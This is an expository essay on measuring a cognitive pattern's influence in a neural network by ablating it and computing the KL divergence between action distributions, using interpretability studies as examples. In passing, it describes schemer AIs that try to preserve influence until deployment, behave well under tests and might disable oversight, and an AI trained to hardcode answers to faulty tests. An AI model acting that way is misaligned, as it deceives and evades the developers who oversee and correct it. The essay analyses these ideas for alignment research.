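# Measuring the influence of a cognitive pattern by removing it: ablation and the KL divergence between action distributions

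## The definition and the problem it was meant to solve

The influence of a cognitive pattern is a proposed measure of how much one computation inside an AI system affects what the system does. To find it, a researcher removes the computation, gives the altered system the same input as before, and calculates how much the probabilities of its possible actions have changed. The suggested metric for that change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard quantity in statistics for comparing two probability distributions.

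Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed the definition in a footnote to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a post of 4 December 2025. The post grew out of a causal graph drawn by Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood, and is about which motivations an AI will have after training. Its answer depends on which computations gain influence during training, so "influence" needed a fairly definite meaning.

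### Networks, ablation and the KL divergence

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. The input list might encode a camera image or a written prompt, and everything the model receives before it acts is called the context. The numbers pass through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same across contexts. The intermediate results, called activations, change with the context.

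The last layer produces one score for each available action, the action's logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

Suppose a cleaning robot can grab, move on or wait, and in some context the logits for these actions are 3.81, 1.39 and 0. Their exponentials are about 45, 4 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 50, gives probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. These probabilities are the robot's action distribution in that context. Only the differences between logits matter. Adding 5 to all three would multiply every exponential by the same factor, which the division would cancel. In a language model, the action is usually the choice of the next token, a word or piece of a word, and the distribution has many thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same.

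Ablation means disabling part of a network by overwriting its weights or its activations. Allen Newell introduced the word to AI in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition, by analogy with the removal of parts of an organism. Overwriting weights affects every later run of the network, while overwriting activations affects only the current run. Researchers can also ablate a direction. The activations at one layer form a vector, and a piece of information may lie along a direction in the vector space that doesn't match any single activation. To ablate a direction d (a vector of length one), a researcher replaces the activation vector a with a − (a·d)d, which removes the part of a that lies along d and leaves the rest unchanged.

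Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced the divergence that bears their names in 1951. Write p for the default distribution, meaning the action probabilities of the unmodified model, and q for the intervened distribution, the probabilities after the ablation. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_a q(a)\,\ln\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}$$

The KL divergence is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over all actions, weighted by the new probabilities. It is measured in nats. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, with no upper limit. Swapping the two distributions generally changes the result, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense.

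### Why the argument needs a notion of influence

People had already offered several guesses about what will drive the decisions of very capable AIs. Such systems might pursue reward for its own sake, or training might leave them with a patchwork of situation-specific habits or some almost arbitrary long-term goal. Mallen observes that these guesses all share the justification that each kind of AI would behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours. (In reinforcement learning, a scoring procedure assigns rewards to the system's actions, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded actions more probable.) The behavioral selection model generalises this into the claim that we should expect an AI to have the cognitive patterns whose behaviour causes those same patterns to be selected.

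A cognitive pattern is a computation within an AI that influences its actions, possibly only in some contexts. Mallen credits the standard example to the researcher Alex Turner, who describes a pattern that runs a particular grasping routine whenever a robot's trash detector activates near the centre of its view. If grabbing trash earns reward, training strengthens the circuits that led to the grabbing. A pattern is influential when it is "counterfactually responsible" for the AI's actions, by which Mallen means that it significantly affects action probabilities across many contexts. A pattern is selected, by definition, when it gains influence.

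A motivation is a cognitive pattern that favours the actions it expects to lead to some outcome X. Mallen describes this as voting for those actions. In the network, a pattern's vote for an action is naturally read as the amount it adds to that action's logit. A motivation need not be ambitious; one of the post's examples is that code should have a closing bracket after an opening one.

The post's simplified coding agent shows how the argument uses influence. Its reward is the number of test cases passed plus a score from a reward model, a second network that grades the output. Mallen draws a causal graph that runs from the agent's actions, through test results and grades, to reward, and then to a node labelled "I have influence through deployment", where "I" is the pattern. Mallen predicts how a pattern will fare by asking what actions it would choose and how strongly those actions lead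 to that node.

Quite different motivations do equally well on this test. A reward-seeker wants the reward itself. A schemer has a longer-term goal, such as a world full of paperclips. It wants long-term power to achieve that goal, so it tries to keep its influence until deployment. A kludge is a bundle of smaller motivations, such as passing tests and pleasing the grader, whose weights happen to add up to high-reward behaviour. In the idealised case, all three behave the same way in training because only one behaviour earns the most reward. After training, their behaviour can differ. A schemer might disable oversight, while a kludge might do nothing coherent. Mallen returned to this point in May 2026 in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, arguing that near-identical training behaviour can lead to radically different outcomes depending on what motivated it.

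A definition of influence is supposed to help when the training record looks the same under every hypothesis. In that case, a claim like "the schemer has more influence than the kludge" has to be about something other than the training record. It could be about behaviour in new situations, which the post describes ways to test. In an "honest test", for instance, developers credibly offer the AI high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker accepts, while a pattern that wants to keep its influence into deployment declines because it knows the developers would train the tendency away. But a pattern that cares about deployment has particular reason to look good in tests, so a measure based on the network's internals would be useful. The footnote points towards one, though Mallen does not present it as a working audit tool.

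The wider model has limits that no definition of influence would fix. It combines selection by behaviour with what Mallen calls implicit priors, meaning everything else that makes some patterns more likely than others, such as habits left over from pretraining or the smaller number of parameters needed to store simple patterns. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* also acknowledges that the original post left out the effect of an AI's own reflection and deliberation on its motivations, which "might be the dominant cause". The measure of influence could still be sound if the account of selection were wrong, since it only measures what a pattern is doing in the network now.

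### The formula in the footnote

The post's formal version of influence is one line:

Influence(intervention; context) = KL(intervention(model)(context) || model(context))

A cognitive pattern's influence is KL(q || p) for a stated removal operation and a stated context. Here p is the default distribution, model(context), and q is the distribution the model produces in the same context after the intervention has been applied to it. The footnote adds that a pattern gains influence when ablating it has a larger effect than before.

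The formula includes the intervention but not the cognitive pattern itself, because Mallen suggests defining a pattern by what one would do to the model to remove it. Mallen gives two examples, setting some weights to zero and ablating a direction in activation space, but warns that such operations "don't clearly correspond to something meaningful" and are only illustrative. The KL divergence is also just one example of a divergence one might use. It would be unfair to criticise the footnote as if it were a finished theory, but it is the post's only precise account of influence, and most of the post's argument depends on that concept.

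The footnote is also in some tension with the main text. Mallen says that attributing motivations to an AI is only a way of modelling its inputs and outputs, with no claim that anything resembling a motivation exists inside. According to another footnote, the vocabulary can describe any AI, since for each context one can posit a seeker of whichever action the AI takes there. This is harmless as a way of describing behavior, maybe even useful, but it is hard to reconcile with a definition by removal. If "reward-seeker" only summarizes how the whole network behaves, there may be no weights to zero and no direction to project out, and so no intervention for the formula to measure. The measure applies most easily to patterns like the trash-grabber, which the post describes as a circuit.

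One commenter found the post hard to parse because its terms were loosely defined, and asked for short, near-formal definitions of cognitive pattern, context, influence, selection and motivation in terms of neurons, weights and activations. Another was uneasy about the step from higher reward to "influence through deployment", which sounded like an assumption that AIs will seek power. Mallen replied that the phrase means only a pattern's influence on behaviour in deployment. The May 2026 follow-up makes the causal graph more concrete but does not define influence more precisely.

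### The trash-grabbing pattern in numbers

The cleaning robot has a piece of trash in front of it. The unmodified network gives probabilities p = (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) for grab, move on and wait. After a researcher ablates the trash-grabbing pattern, the network gives q = (0.30, 0.50, 0.20) on the same camera image.

| Action | p (default) | q (after removal) | ln(q/p) | q × ln(q/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
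| Grab | 0.90 | 0.30 | −1.10 | −0.33 |
| Move on | 0.08 | 0.50 | 1.83 | 0.92 |
| Wait | 0.02 | 0.20 | 2.30 | 0.46 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | 1.05 |

The pattern's influence in this context is 1.05 nats. Since e^1.05 is about 2.9, an action drawn from the ablated robot is, in geometric average, about 2.9 times as probable for that robot as for the intact one. The term for grabbing is negative, even though the pattern is for grabbing. The positive terms come from the two actions that became more likely after the ablation.

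The same change can be expressed in logits. Logits of 0.41 for grabbing, 0.92 for moving on and 0 for waiting would produce q. Relative to waiting, removing the pattern lowered the logit for grabbing by 3.40 and the logit for moving on by 0.47. If the pattern acts simply by adding to logits, these are the amounts it added relative to waiting. In a real network it might act through many later layers, and the differences would still describe the net effect of removing it, but not how that effect came about.

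With no trash in view, the trash detector is inactive, so removing the pattern leaves the three probabilities unchanged. Every ratio q/p is then 1, every logarithm is 0, and the influence is 0. This assumes that the removal affects only the trash-grabbing pattern. If the weights that the researcher zeroed also helped the robot steer around furniture, the probabilities would shift even with no trash in view, and the formula would include that shift in the pattern's influence.

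### What someone has to settle before computing it

To calculate a number from the formula, a researcher must choose what to remove, what to replace it with, which divergence to compute, and which actions and contexts to count. Recent studies of the internals of language models use much the same method but make these choices differently.

The choice of what to remove is the one closest to the footnote's warning. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a method for splitting a model's weights into components and judging which of them matter for a given input. Ideally, one could ablate the components judged unimportant in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output, and the KL divergence measures how nearly this holds. In that method, ablation and KL divergence help decide where the boundaries between components should fall, whereas Mallen's formula takes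 a boundary as given.

An ablation has to replace the removed component's output with another value, because the later layers still need an input. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability*, require that the ablated model differ from the original only in the value of the chosen component. For a "total" ablation, the new value must also carry no information about the input, though a partial ablation lets it depend on the input. Many values meet the condition for a total ablation. Zero is a common choice, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls it arbitrary, since nothing in training makes zero a neutral state for a component. It also lists alternatives, including the component's average over other inputs and the constant that least harms the model's performance.

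The choice of divergence is also open. *IHDec* (2026) applies the footnote's idea to the input, measuring the influence of one part of a prompt by deleting it and comparing the model's outputs. But it uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, partly because KL becomes infinite when one distribution gives zero probability to an outcome that is possible under the other. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) keeps KL but reverses the order of the distributions, computing KL(p || q) after zeroing each of the hundred internal features ranked highest by an attribution score. It also gives a reason to carry out the ablation rather than estimate its effect from the slope of the divergence at the unmodified model. KL is at its minimum there, so the slope is zero and the estimate would be zero for every feature, whatever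 its true effect.

The formula covers one decision at a time, while the definition in the post's main text refers to effects "across many contexts". *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) shows one way to extend the measurement to many decisions in a language model. The intact model writes an answer, and the ablated model then reads it token by token. At each step, the researchers compute the KL divergence between the two models' predictions for the next token, and they average the results over the whole answer. Because both models see the same text, early differences in their predictions cannot compound. The average still depends on the choice of prompts. Similarly, if the cleaning robot meets trash in one context out of a hundred, its trash-grabbing pattern has an influence of 1.05 nats in that context but about 0.01 nats averaged over all hundred.

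## Identifying a pattern by the operation that removes it

The formula in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* identifies a pattern only by the intervention that removes it, so a researcher can measure a pattern's influence without first settling what a motive is or where it sits in the network. But if two researchers want to study trash-grabbing, and one zeroes some weights while the other projects out a direction, they have defined two different patterns. Neither definition can be wrong, but the result measures the influence of trash-grabbing only if the operation removes trash-grabbing, and most of the difficulty lies in checking whether it does.

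### The available operations

The simplest operation is to set to zero the output of a neuron, the output of an attention head (a unit in a language model that moves information between tokens), or the weights that produce either. In *How Do You Act?*, Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) did this to agents trained on three control tasks, such as swinging up a pole attached to a cart. They set blocks of 5% to 90% of a layer's units to zero and recorded the agent's score. Zeroing units 100 to 119 of the first layer made the cart-and-pole agent fail its task, while zeroing most other blocks of that size had little effect. Some ablations raised an agent's score. The researchers chose the blocks by position, without targeting a particular pattern, and they measured scores rather than the action probabilities that Mallen's formula would need.

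Neurons and attention heads are convenient to ablate, but they may not correspond to the network's functional parts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports that the functional parts of a small language model's attention layers typically span several heads. Zeroing one head would then remove parts of several computations, perhaps without completely removing any of them.

Projecting a direction v out of an activation h avoids the dependence on single units and leaves h − (h·v)v. If h = (3, 1, 2) and v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), then h·v = 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6, and subtracting 2.6v = (1.56, 2.08, 0) leaves (1.44, −1.08, 2), which has no component along v. Zeroing the first neuron is the special case v = (1, 0, 0) and gives (0, 1, 2). Editing the weights can produce the same ablation. If the next layer multiplies h by a matrix W, replacing W with W − (Wv)vᵀ has the same effect on that layer, but every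 later layer that takes h directly as input would need the same edit.

Projecting out one direction often leaves the information readable from others. Suppose the concept is "trash in view" and a researcher projects out the direction a linear classifier uses to detect it. A second classifier, trained on what is left, may still succeed. Concept erasure aims to defeat every linear classifier at once, a condition known as linear guardedness. For a yes-or-no concept, it holds when the activations with the concept and those without it have the same mean. *LEACE* (2023) gives an exact formula for getting there with the smallest average squared change to the activations:

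$$h' = h - \Sigma^{1/2} P\, \Sigma^{+1/2}(h - \mu)$$

Here μ is the mean activation and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the activations vary together. The factor Σ^{+1/2} rescales the centred activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P keeps only the part along which the two groups differ, and Σ^{1/2} undoes the rescaling before the subtraction. A researcher who knows which inputs contain trash can use a simpler version. Suppose images with trash have mean activation (4, 1), images without it have mean activation (2, 1), and the two kinds are equally common. Subtracting (1, 0) from every activation in the first group and adding (1, 0) to every activation in the second gives both groups the mean (3, 1).

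*MidSteer* (2026) proves that a simple way of steering a concept out of a model is a special case of LEACE when the activations have mean zero and vary equally and independently in every direction. Real activations are far from meeting these conditions, so the two operations will usually differ. Erasure blocks only linear readouts, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes erasure over all the data from the stricter condition that the concept be unreadable within each category of the task. For example, trash might raise an activation in kitchens and lower it by the same amount in offices. The overall means with and without trash would then match, but a later layer with access to the room type could still detect the trash.

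Parameter decomposition splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces of the form UVᵀ, each of which reads along one direction V and writes along another direction U. Removing a piece means subtracting it from the matrix. This can be more selective than projection. For example, if the trash detector feeds both a grabbing routine and a map of the room, projecting the detector's direction out of the activations cuts off both, whereas subtracting the right piece of the weights could cut only the link to the grabbing routine.

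### Perception, belief and motive

An operation measures a pattern's influence only if it removes all of the pattern and little else. Removing little else is harder, because there are many ways to stop a robot from grabbing trash. A researcher could remove the tendency to grab, block the trash classifier's input, or disable the arm controller. When trash is in view, all three could produce the same intervened distribution q, and therefore the same influence of 1.05 nats, so the researcher can't tell from a single KL divergence which operation was used.

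The classifier is a cognitive pattern too, and 1.05 nats is a fair measure of its influence, but it would be a mistake to attribute that number to a motive. Telling the two cases apart requires contexts in which the robot would behave differently. A robot with a disabled classifier would fail not only to grab trash but also to report it or steer around it, while a robot that had lost only the tendency to grab would still do both.

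Beliefs are harder to separate from motivations than perception is. A motivation depends on a belief about which actions lead to its outcome, and removing either can change the same action probabilities. Mallen acknowledges in a footnote that the distinction can be ambiguous, and gives an example in another. Suppose an AI is penalised for refusing to hardcode the answer to a faulty test case. Training might make it want to hardcode answers, or might teach it that the developers wanted hardcoding. The AI would behave differently in these two cases once the developers convinced it that they don't want hardcoded answers. An ablation measured only on the original coding tasks would not detect this difference.

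A study of a maze-solving network shows how easily a perceptual ablation can be mistaken for a motivational one. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a network trained to reach cheese that was always in the top-right region of the maze. When the researchers moved the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the top-right corner. To find the internal basis of the cheese goal, they identified 11 of the 128 channels at a layer about halfway through the network that seemed to track the cheese's position. Each channel is a grid of activations laid out like the maze.

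They first replaced those channels' activations with activations from other mazes. Across 200 mazes, the most probable action at the square where the paths to the cheese and the corner diverge changed 40% of the time if the other maze's cheese was somewhere else, and 11% of the time if it was in the same place. So the channels carry mainly, though not only, the cheese's location. The contrast was weaker when averaged over all squares. Action probabilities moved by 1.26% with the cheese elsewhere and 0.88% with it in the same place, compared with 0.54% and 0.60% for 11 randomly chosen channels. The channels also fail the first half of the condition, since physically moving the cheese redirected the network more effectively than editing all 11, which suggests that other parts of the network track the cheese too.

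Mini and colleagues built a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from the activations for the same maze with it. Subtracting this vector while the network ran substantially reduced the probability of moves towards the cheese. They reasonably conclude that the subtraction probably removes the ability to see cheese at a particular location, rather than a desire for cheese. Mallen's formula would give a sizeable influence even if the removed pattern were mistaken for that desire. In most of the mazes they inspected, the altered network behaved just as the intact one did when the cheese was hidden. The vector also worked in another maze only if the cheese there was within about two squares of its original position, whereas removing a desire for cheese should work wherever the cheese is. They also report mazes where the altered network's behaviour does not match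 the intact network's behaviour with hidden cheese, so their explanation is incomplete.

They made a second vector for the top-right corner. Adding it drew the network towards the corner, but subtracting it did not make the network less likely to go there. Being able to steer a network by adding a vector therefore doesn't show that the network currently relies on that direction.

### Controls for specificity

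Any sufficiently large change to an activation will disturb the output, so researchers need to compare a removal with random removals of the same size. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) ran this control on BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. To erase a grammatical property, they trained linear classifiers to detect it, projected out the directions the classifiers used, and repeated this until new classifiers did no better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured the KL divergence between the model's word predictions before and after the removal. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions.

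| Property erased | Directions removed | KL, property erased | KL, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation of each word | 738 | 8.53 | 8.11 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 3.21 | 0.36 |
| Named-entity type | 133 | 1.24 | 0.08 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Erasing grammatical relations did by far the most damage, but it removed 738 of the model's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random ones did nearly as much (last column). The evidence for part of speech is much stronger, because erasing it had about nine times the effect of removing random dimensions. Erasing information about where a phrase starts had no visible effect, even though a classifier could detect it with 85% accuracy, so information can be present at a layer without the later computation using it.

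Elazar and colleagues tested whether the operation had removed too much by giving the erased labels back to the model as extra inputs and retraining the layers after the ablation. If the operation had removed only the property, this should restore the model's word-prediction accuracy. For coarse part of speech, accuracy had dropped from 94% to 62%, and it recovered to 97%. For grammatical relations, it had dropped to 7% and recovered only to 74%, so that erasure had removed other information as well. The test slightly overstates recovery, because the labels and retraining improve even an undamaged model by three or four points.

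The choice of method also affects how much other information is removed. The start of a phrase is a yes-or-no property, so LEACE would need to remove at most one direction (after rescaling) instead of 36. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes a variant called SPLINCE, which also preserves the relationship between the activations and a chosen task. This would help a researcher who knows in advance which abilities to preserve.

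"The same size" has more than one meaning, and *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) shows why that matters. Researchers often compare a model's internal representations of two words by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between their vectors. In the language models GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, Timkey and van Schijndel found that between one and five of the 768 dimensions dominated this measure in the later layers. In one layer of XLNet, a single dimension accounted for more than 99% of the average similarity between random words. They called these rogue dimensions. Their values are far from zero and vary widely. One in XLNet's final layer averaged 180, while the average for all the others was close to zero.

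They then tested whether the models' behaviour depended on the same dimensions. For each dimension in the last four layers, they set its value to zero, computed the KL divergence from the default output to the ablated output, and averaged over 10,000 next-word or missing-word predictions. This is close to Mallen's measure, but with the two distributions in the opposite order. Removing the dimensions that dominated similarity barely changed the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet. In BERT, the mismatch between a dimension's influence on similarity and on behaviour was milder. Rogue dimensions often affected predictions more than ordinary ones, but not nearly in proportion to their size.

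So the distance an ablation moves the activations is a poor guide to its influence, which is one reason to measure the output. Random controls are also harder to design, because in a space with a few enormous dimensions, removing a random direction usually removes far less of the activations' variation than removing a direction chosen because it varies a lot. A fair control should probably match the amount of change to the activations as well as the number of directions, and ideally researchers would report both.

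Another control is to measure how the removal affects the model on unrelated inputs. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, looked for the weights that let a 12-layer language model complete "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd", two common lines of Python code. A naive decomposition of the weights used only those two prompts. It reproduced the completions, but removing any of the resulting pieces badly disrupted the model on other text. Two prompts exercise only a small part of the space of possible activations, so nothing in the procedure constrained what the pieces did elsewhere. A second decomposition also had to reproduce the model's behaviour on general text. It yielded pieces whose removal eliminated one of the completions and left the predictions on other text almost unchanged, with a KL divergence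 below 0.01.

This is a good example of how to test a removal. The researchers judged the side effects of single pieces by the 99th percentile over more than 100,000 words and word fragments of general text, because an average could hide serious damage in rare contexts. As a stricter test than removal, they also swapped the directions that two pieces wrote to, one piece for each completion, and the model then completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np". This result would be hard to explain if removing the pieces had only damaged something the completions needed. Vigouroux and Sharkey point out that short memorised sequences are an easy target, and that a motive active in thousands of different contexts would be a much harder one.

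A result is less likely to be an accident of one method if zeroing some weights, projecting out a direction and erasing a concept all change the action probabilities in the same way across many contexts. But agreement only shows that the operations share an effect. In the maze, subtracting the cheese vector had a similar effect to hiding the cheese, which was evidence against the motivational reading.

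### Directions that work through an unused route

Two operations can even produce the same output on every input while acting on different parts of the network. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives a tiny network as an example. It takes a number x, sets three hidden units to (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second unit plus the third, which is x. The output does not depend on the first unit. The second unit could affect the output but is always zero, so x reaches the output only through the third.

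Zeroing the third unit gives an output of 0. Projecting out the direction v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which doesn't involve the third unit, changes the hidden units to (x/2, −x/2, x), so the output is 2(−x/2) + x = 0. The projection leaves the third unit's signal intact but cancels its effect by transferring variation from the first unit, which doesn't affect the output, to the second, which does. Measured by ablation, this direction and the third unit would have the same influence.

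Makelov and colleagues mainly studied patching, which replaces the part of an activation along v with its value from another input. They found the same effect in the language model GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to Mary. They searched one layer for a direction where patching would make the model favour "John" instead. Patching the best one reduced the model's preference for "Mary" by 46.7% on average, whereas patching the entire layer slightly increased it. When they kept only the part of the direction that affects the next weights' output, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. For a direction in the model's main information channel, the reduction was 140.7% before the same restriction and 127.5% after it.

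In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard the effects it describes as ordinary facts about representations spread over many neurons. They apply the restriction test to the third unit of the tiny network, which everyone agrees is genuine, and the test seems to wrongly reject it. The unit keeps only 20% of its effect. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 should give 5, but the restricted patch gives 1.8.

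This objection depends on the length of the vector used for patching. The readable part of the third unit's direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2), which is shorter than one, and Wu and colleagues patch with it at that length. They say that rescaling it to length one would make the problem worse, but patching along the rescaled vector gives exactly 5, the full effect. The readable part of the "illusory" direction rescales to the same vector, so it also gives 5. With unit vectors, then, the test accepts both the genuine direction and the illusory one in the tiny network. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial there, since rotating the hidden units' coordinates swaps the two directions' roles. Their case for an illusion is stronger in GPT-2, where such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

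Wu and colleagues also question the GPT-2 result because patching changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. That seems too strict for a measure of influence. Several components may share a signal, and a component that consistently shifts the odds matters even if it rarely changes the top answer. The KL divergence would register that shift, but it can't show whether the ablation removed a signal the network was using or opened a route it normally leaves idle. Which of these happens depends partly on the value that replaces the original. A quick check is to compare the effect of removing the direction with the effect of removing the whole component. If the first is large and the second is almost zero, then either the component contains parts that cancel or the ablation has created a new pathway.

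### A number without a pattern

Suppose someone picks a random direction, calls it "the desire for paperclips", and projects it out. The KL divergence will almost certainly be positive. In the part-of-speech control for BERT, for example, removing random directions gave 0.36. A positive result therefore doesn't show that the network contains the named pattern. This may seem to make the definition empty, since some operation is always available and always gives a result.

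Other interpretability methods have had this problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "significant" activity with a standard analysis. The paper collects cases in which interpretability methods, including causal ones, find plausible explanations in networks with random weights. It proposes running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network and reporting the result only if it is clearly better for the trained network. Partially trained copies can serve as further comparisons.

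For an influence measurement, the comparison should repeat the search for the direction as well as the ablation. A researcher who tries a thousand directions and keeps the most disruptive one will measure a large effect in almost any network. Mini and colleagues raise a milder version of this worry about their own work, where they may have picked channels partly because they affected the actions more. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls passing the comparison a low bar. Passing would rule out that a direction's effect came from the architecture alone, but the cheese vector might well pass and still be about perception.

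Parameter decomposition is more ambitious because it tries to find the parts from the network's own structure. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) explains that a set of components could add up to the right weights and still have nothing to do with the network's mechanisms, so the method also requires that the components an input does not need be removable in any combination. It assumes that mechanisms add together in the weights, at least approximately. The removal requirement also reveals a problem that the formula alone does not show. If two components cancel each other on some input, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the output. A researcher would therefore report zero influence if they treated the pair as a single pattern, but two influential patterns if they treated the components separately.

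Current decompositions only partly meet the requirement. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* split a language model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 active pieces, of which an average of 205 mattered at any one position in the text. The researchers then used an optimiser to find the most harmful way to ablate the pieces judged unimportant. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation and 25 after 160 steps, which is enough to wreck the predictions. They argue that complete resistance to such attacks isn't necessarily desirable, but a result this large means the pieces are not yet cleanly separable mechanisms. They note in a footnote that one would first have to accept that such mechanisms exist in realistic networks.

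I don't think the objection defeats the definition, but it does limit what the number can establish.

The KL divergence correctly measures how much the operation changed the action distribution. Whether the operation removed a trash-grabbing pattern is a separate empirical claim that must be tested. If it did, the effect should vanish when no trash is in view, probability should move away from grabbing in particular, the robot should still be able to see trash and move its arm, and random removals of matched size should have much less effect. The numpy and pandas pieces pass tests of this kind. No study described here shows the same for a motivation. The closest attempt, the cheese vector, turned out to mostly reflect where the network detected the cheese.

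## What is put in place of the removed part

An ablation must replace the removed part's output with another value, because the later layers still need an input. The KL divergence measures how much that replacement changes the model's action distribution. For the same pattern in the same context, the choice of replacement can change the measured influence from over one nat to zero.

### Five replacement values

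Write A(x) for the component's output on input x, and M(x, a) for the model's action distribution when it runs on x with that output set to a. The default distribution is then M(x, A(x)), or M(x) for short. Let X be an input drawn at random from some reference set, and X′ another one drawn independently of x. Researchers mostly use these replacements:

| Ablation | Value that replaces A(x) |
|---|---|
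| Zero | 0 |
| Mean | E[A(X′)], the component's average over the reference set |
| Resample | A(X′), its value on a random other input |
| Counterfactual | A(π(x)), its value on π(x), an edited version of x |
| Optimal | a\*, the constant a that minimises E[L(M(X, a), M(X))] |

Here L is a loss, a measure of how far the ablated output is from the default output.

Zero ablation tests what the model would do if the component wrote nothing. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average on the current input. Zero ablation removes both parts. Mean ablation is milder because it removes only the deviation, so it measures only what the component adds by responding to the current input.

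Resampling replaces the component's output with the output it produced on another input. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) note that this differs from mean ablation, which inserts an average activation, whereas resampling averages the effects of many real activations. They consider resampling probably the most principled choice because the network itself produced every inserted value. Single draws are noisy, so they used 15 alternative prompts for each measurement.

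Counterfactual ablation isolates one difference between two inputs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model completing "The Colosseum is in". Inserting activations from "The Louvre is in" affects the components that process the landmark, and inserting activations from an Italian version of the sentence affects those that process the language. A component with the same activation on both landmark prompts, perhaps one that detects factual statements about locations, would show no effect when the Louvre activations are inserted, even if the answer depends heavily on it.

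Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson introduced, measures how closely the model could match its default behaviour if the component carried no information about the input.

The cleaning robot example shows how much the results can differ. Suppose the trash-grabbing pattern outputs a single number s, which is 1 when trash is in view and 0 otherwise. The logits are 0.41 + 3.40s for grabbing, 0.92 + 0.47s for moving on, and 0 for waiting. These logits give the same probabilities as before, both with the pattern on and with it off. Half the reference images contain trash, and each counterfactual image is the same scene with the trash added or removed. The loss for optimal ablation is KL(q || p).

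| Ablation | Replacement for s | Influence, trash in view | Influence, no trash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1.05 | 0 | 0.52 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Resample | 0 or 1 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Counterfactual | the opposite of s | 1.05 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Optimal | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

(The resampling figures average the divergences from separate draws; averaging the outputs first would give smaller ones.)

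In an empty room, only zero ablation gives an influence of zero. Mean ablation makes the robot act as if half a piece of trash were in view. A researcher can therefore check that a pattern's influence vanishes when its trigger is absent only if the replacement matches the pattern's resting value. The measured influence also depends on the reference set. If the researcher had collected only images with trash, the mean, resampled and optimal values would all be 1, and the pattern would appear to have no influence even when the robot sees trash.

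The mean and the optimal constant are the same here because the logits are linear in s. For this order of the KL divergence, averaging the logits of several distributions gives the distribution with the smallest average divergence from them. Li and Janson give a similar result for squared error, where the mean is the best constant if the later computation is linear in the component's output. In most settings the later computation is highly nonlinear, and the mean can then be an arbitrarily poor choice.

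### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can disturb the output. Deletion removes information about the input that later layers needed, while spoofing inserts false information. The inserted value may fit a different input x′, so that the network treats the actual input x as though it were x′. Alternatively, it may contradict information from other components, so that the network has to process a combination it wasn't trained to handle.

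They illustrate this with a classifier that has two possible inputs, relies entirely on one component to tell them apart, and is always certain of its answer. Its default output is (1, 0) for one input and (0, 1) for the other. If the component's information were merely missing, a sensible output would be (0.5, 0.5), and the KL divergence from default to ablated output would be ln 2, about 0.69 nats. If someone instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the classifier becomes certain of the wrong answer. The divergence is then infinite, but it measures the effect of wrong information rather than missing information.

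The robot's counterfactual row has a milder form of the same problem. Swapping in the opposite value of s compares a correct report with a false one, which is why the row's average influence, 0.92 nats, is the largest in the table.

To isolate deletion, Li and Janson start from total ablation, where the replacement is independent of the input. Every total ablation deletes all the information the component carried about x, so if two of them do different amounts of damage, they argue, the difference can't be due to deletion. The least harmful one is therefore the best estimate. It also turns out to be a constant, and the proof is short. For any fixed value a, let

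$$g(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(M(X,a),\,M(X))\big]$$

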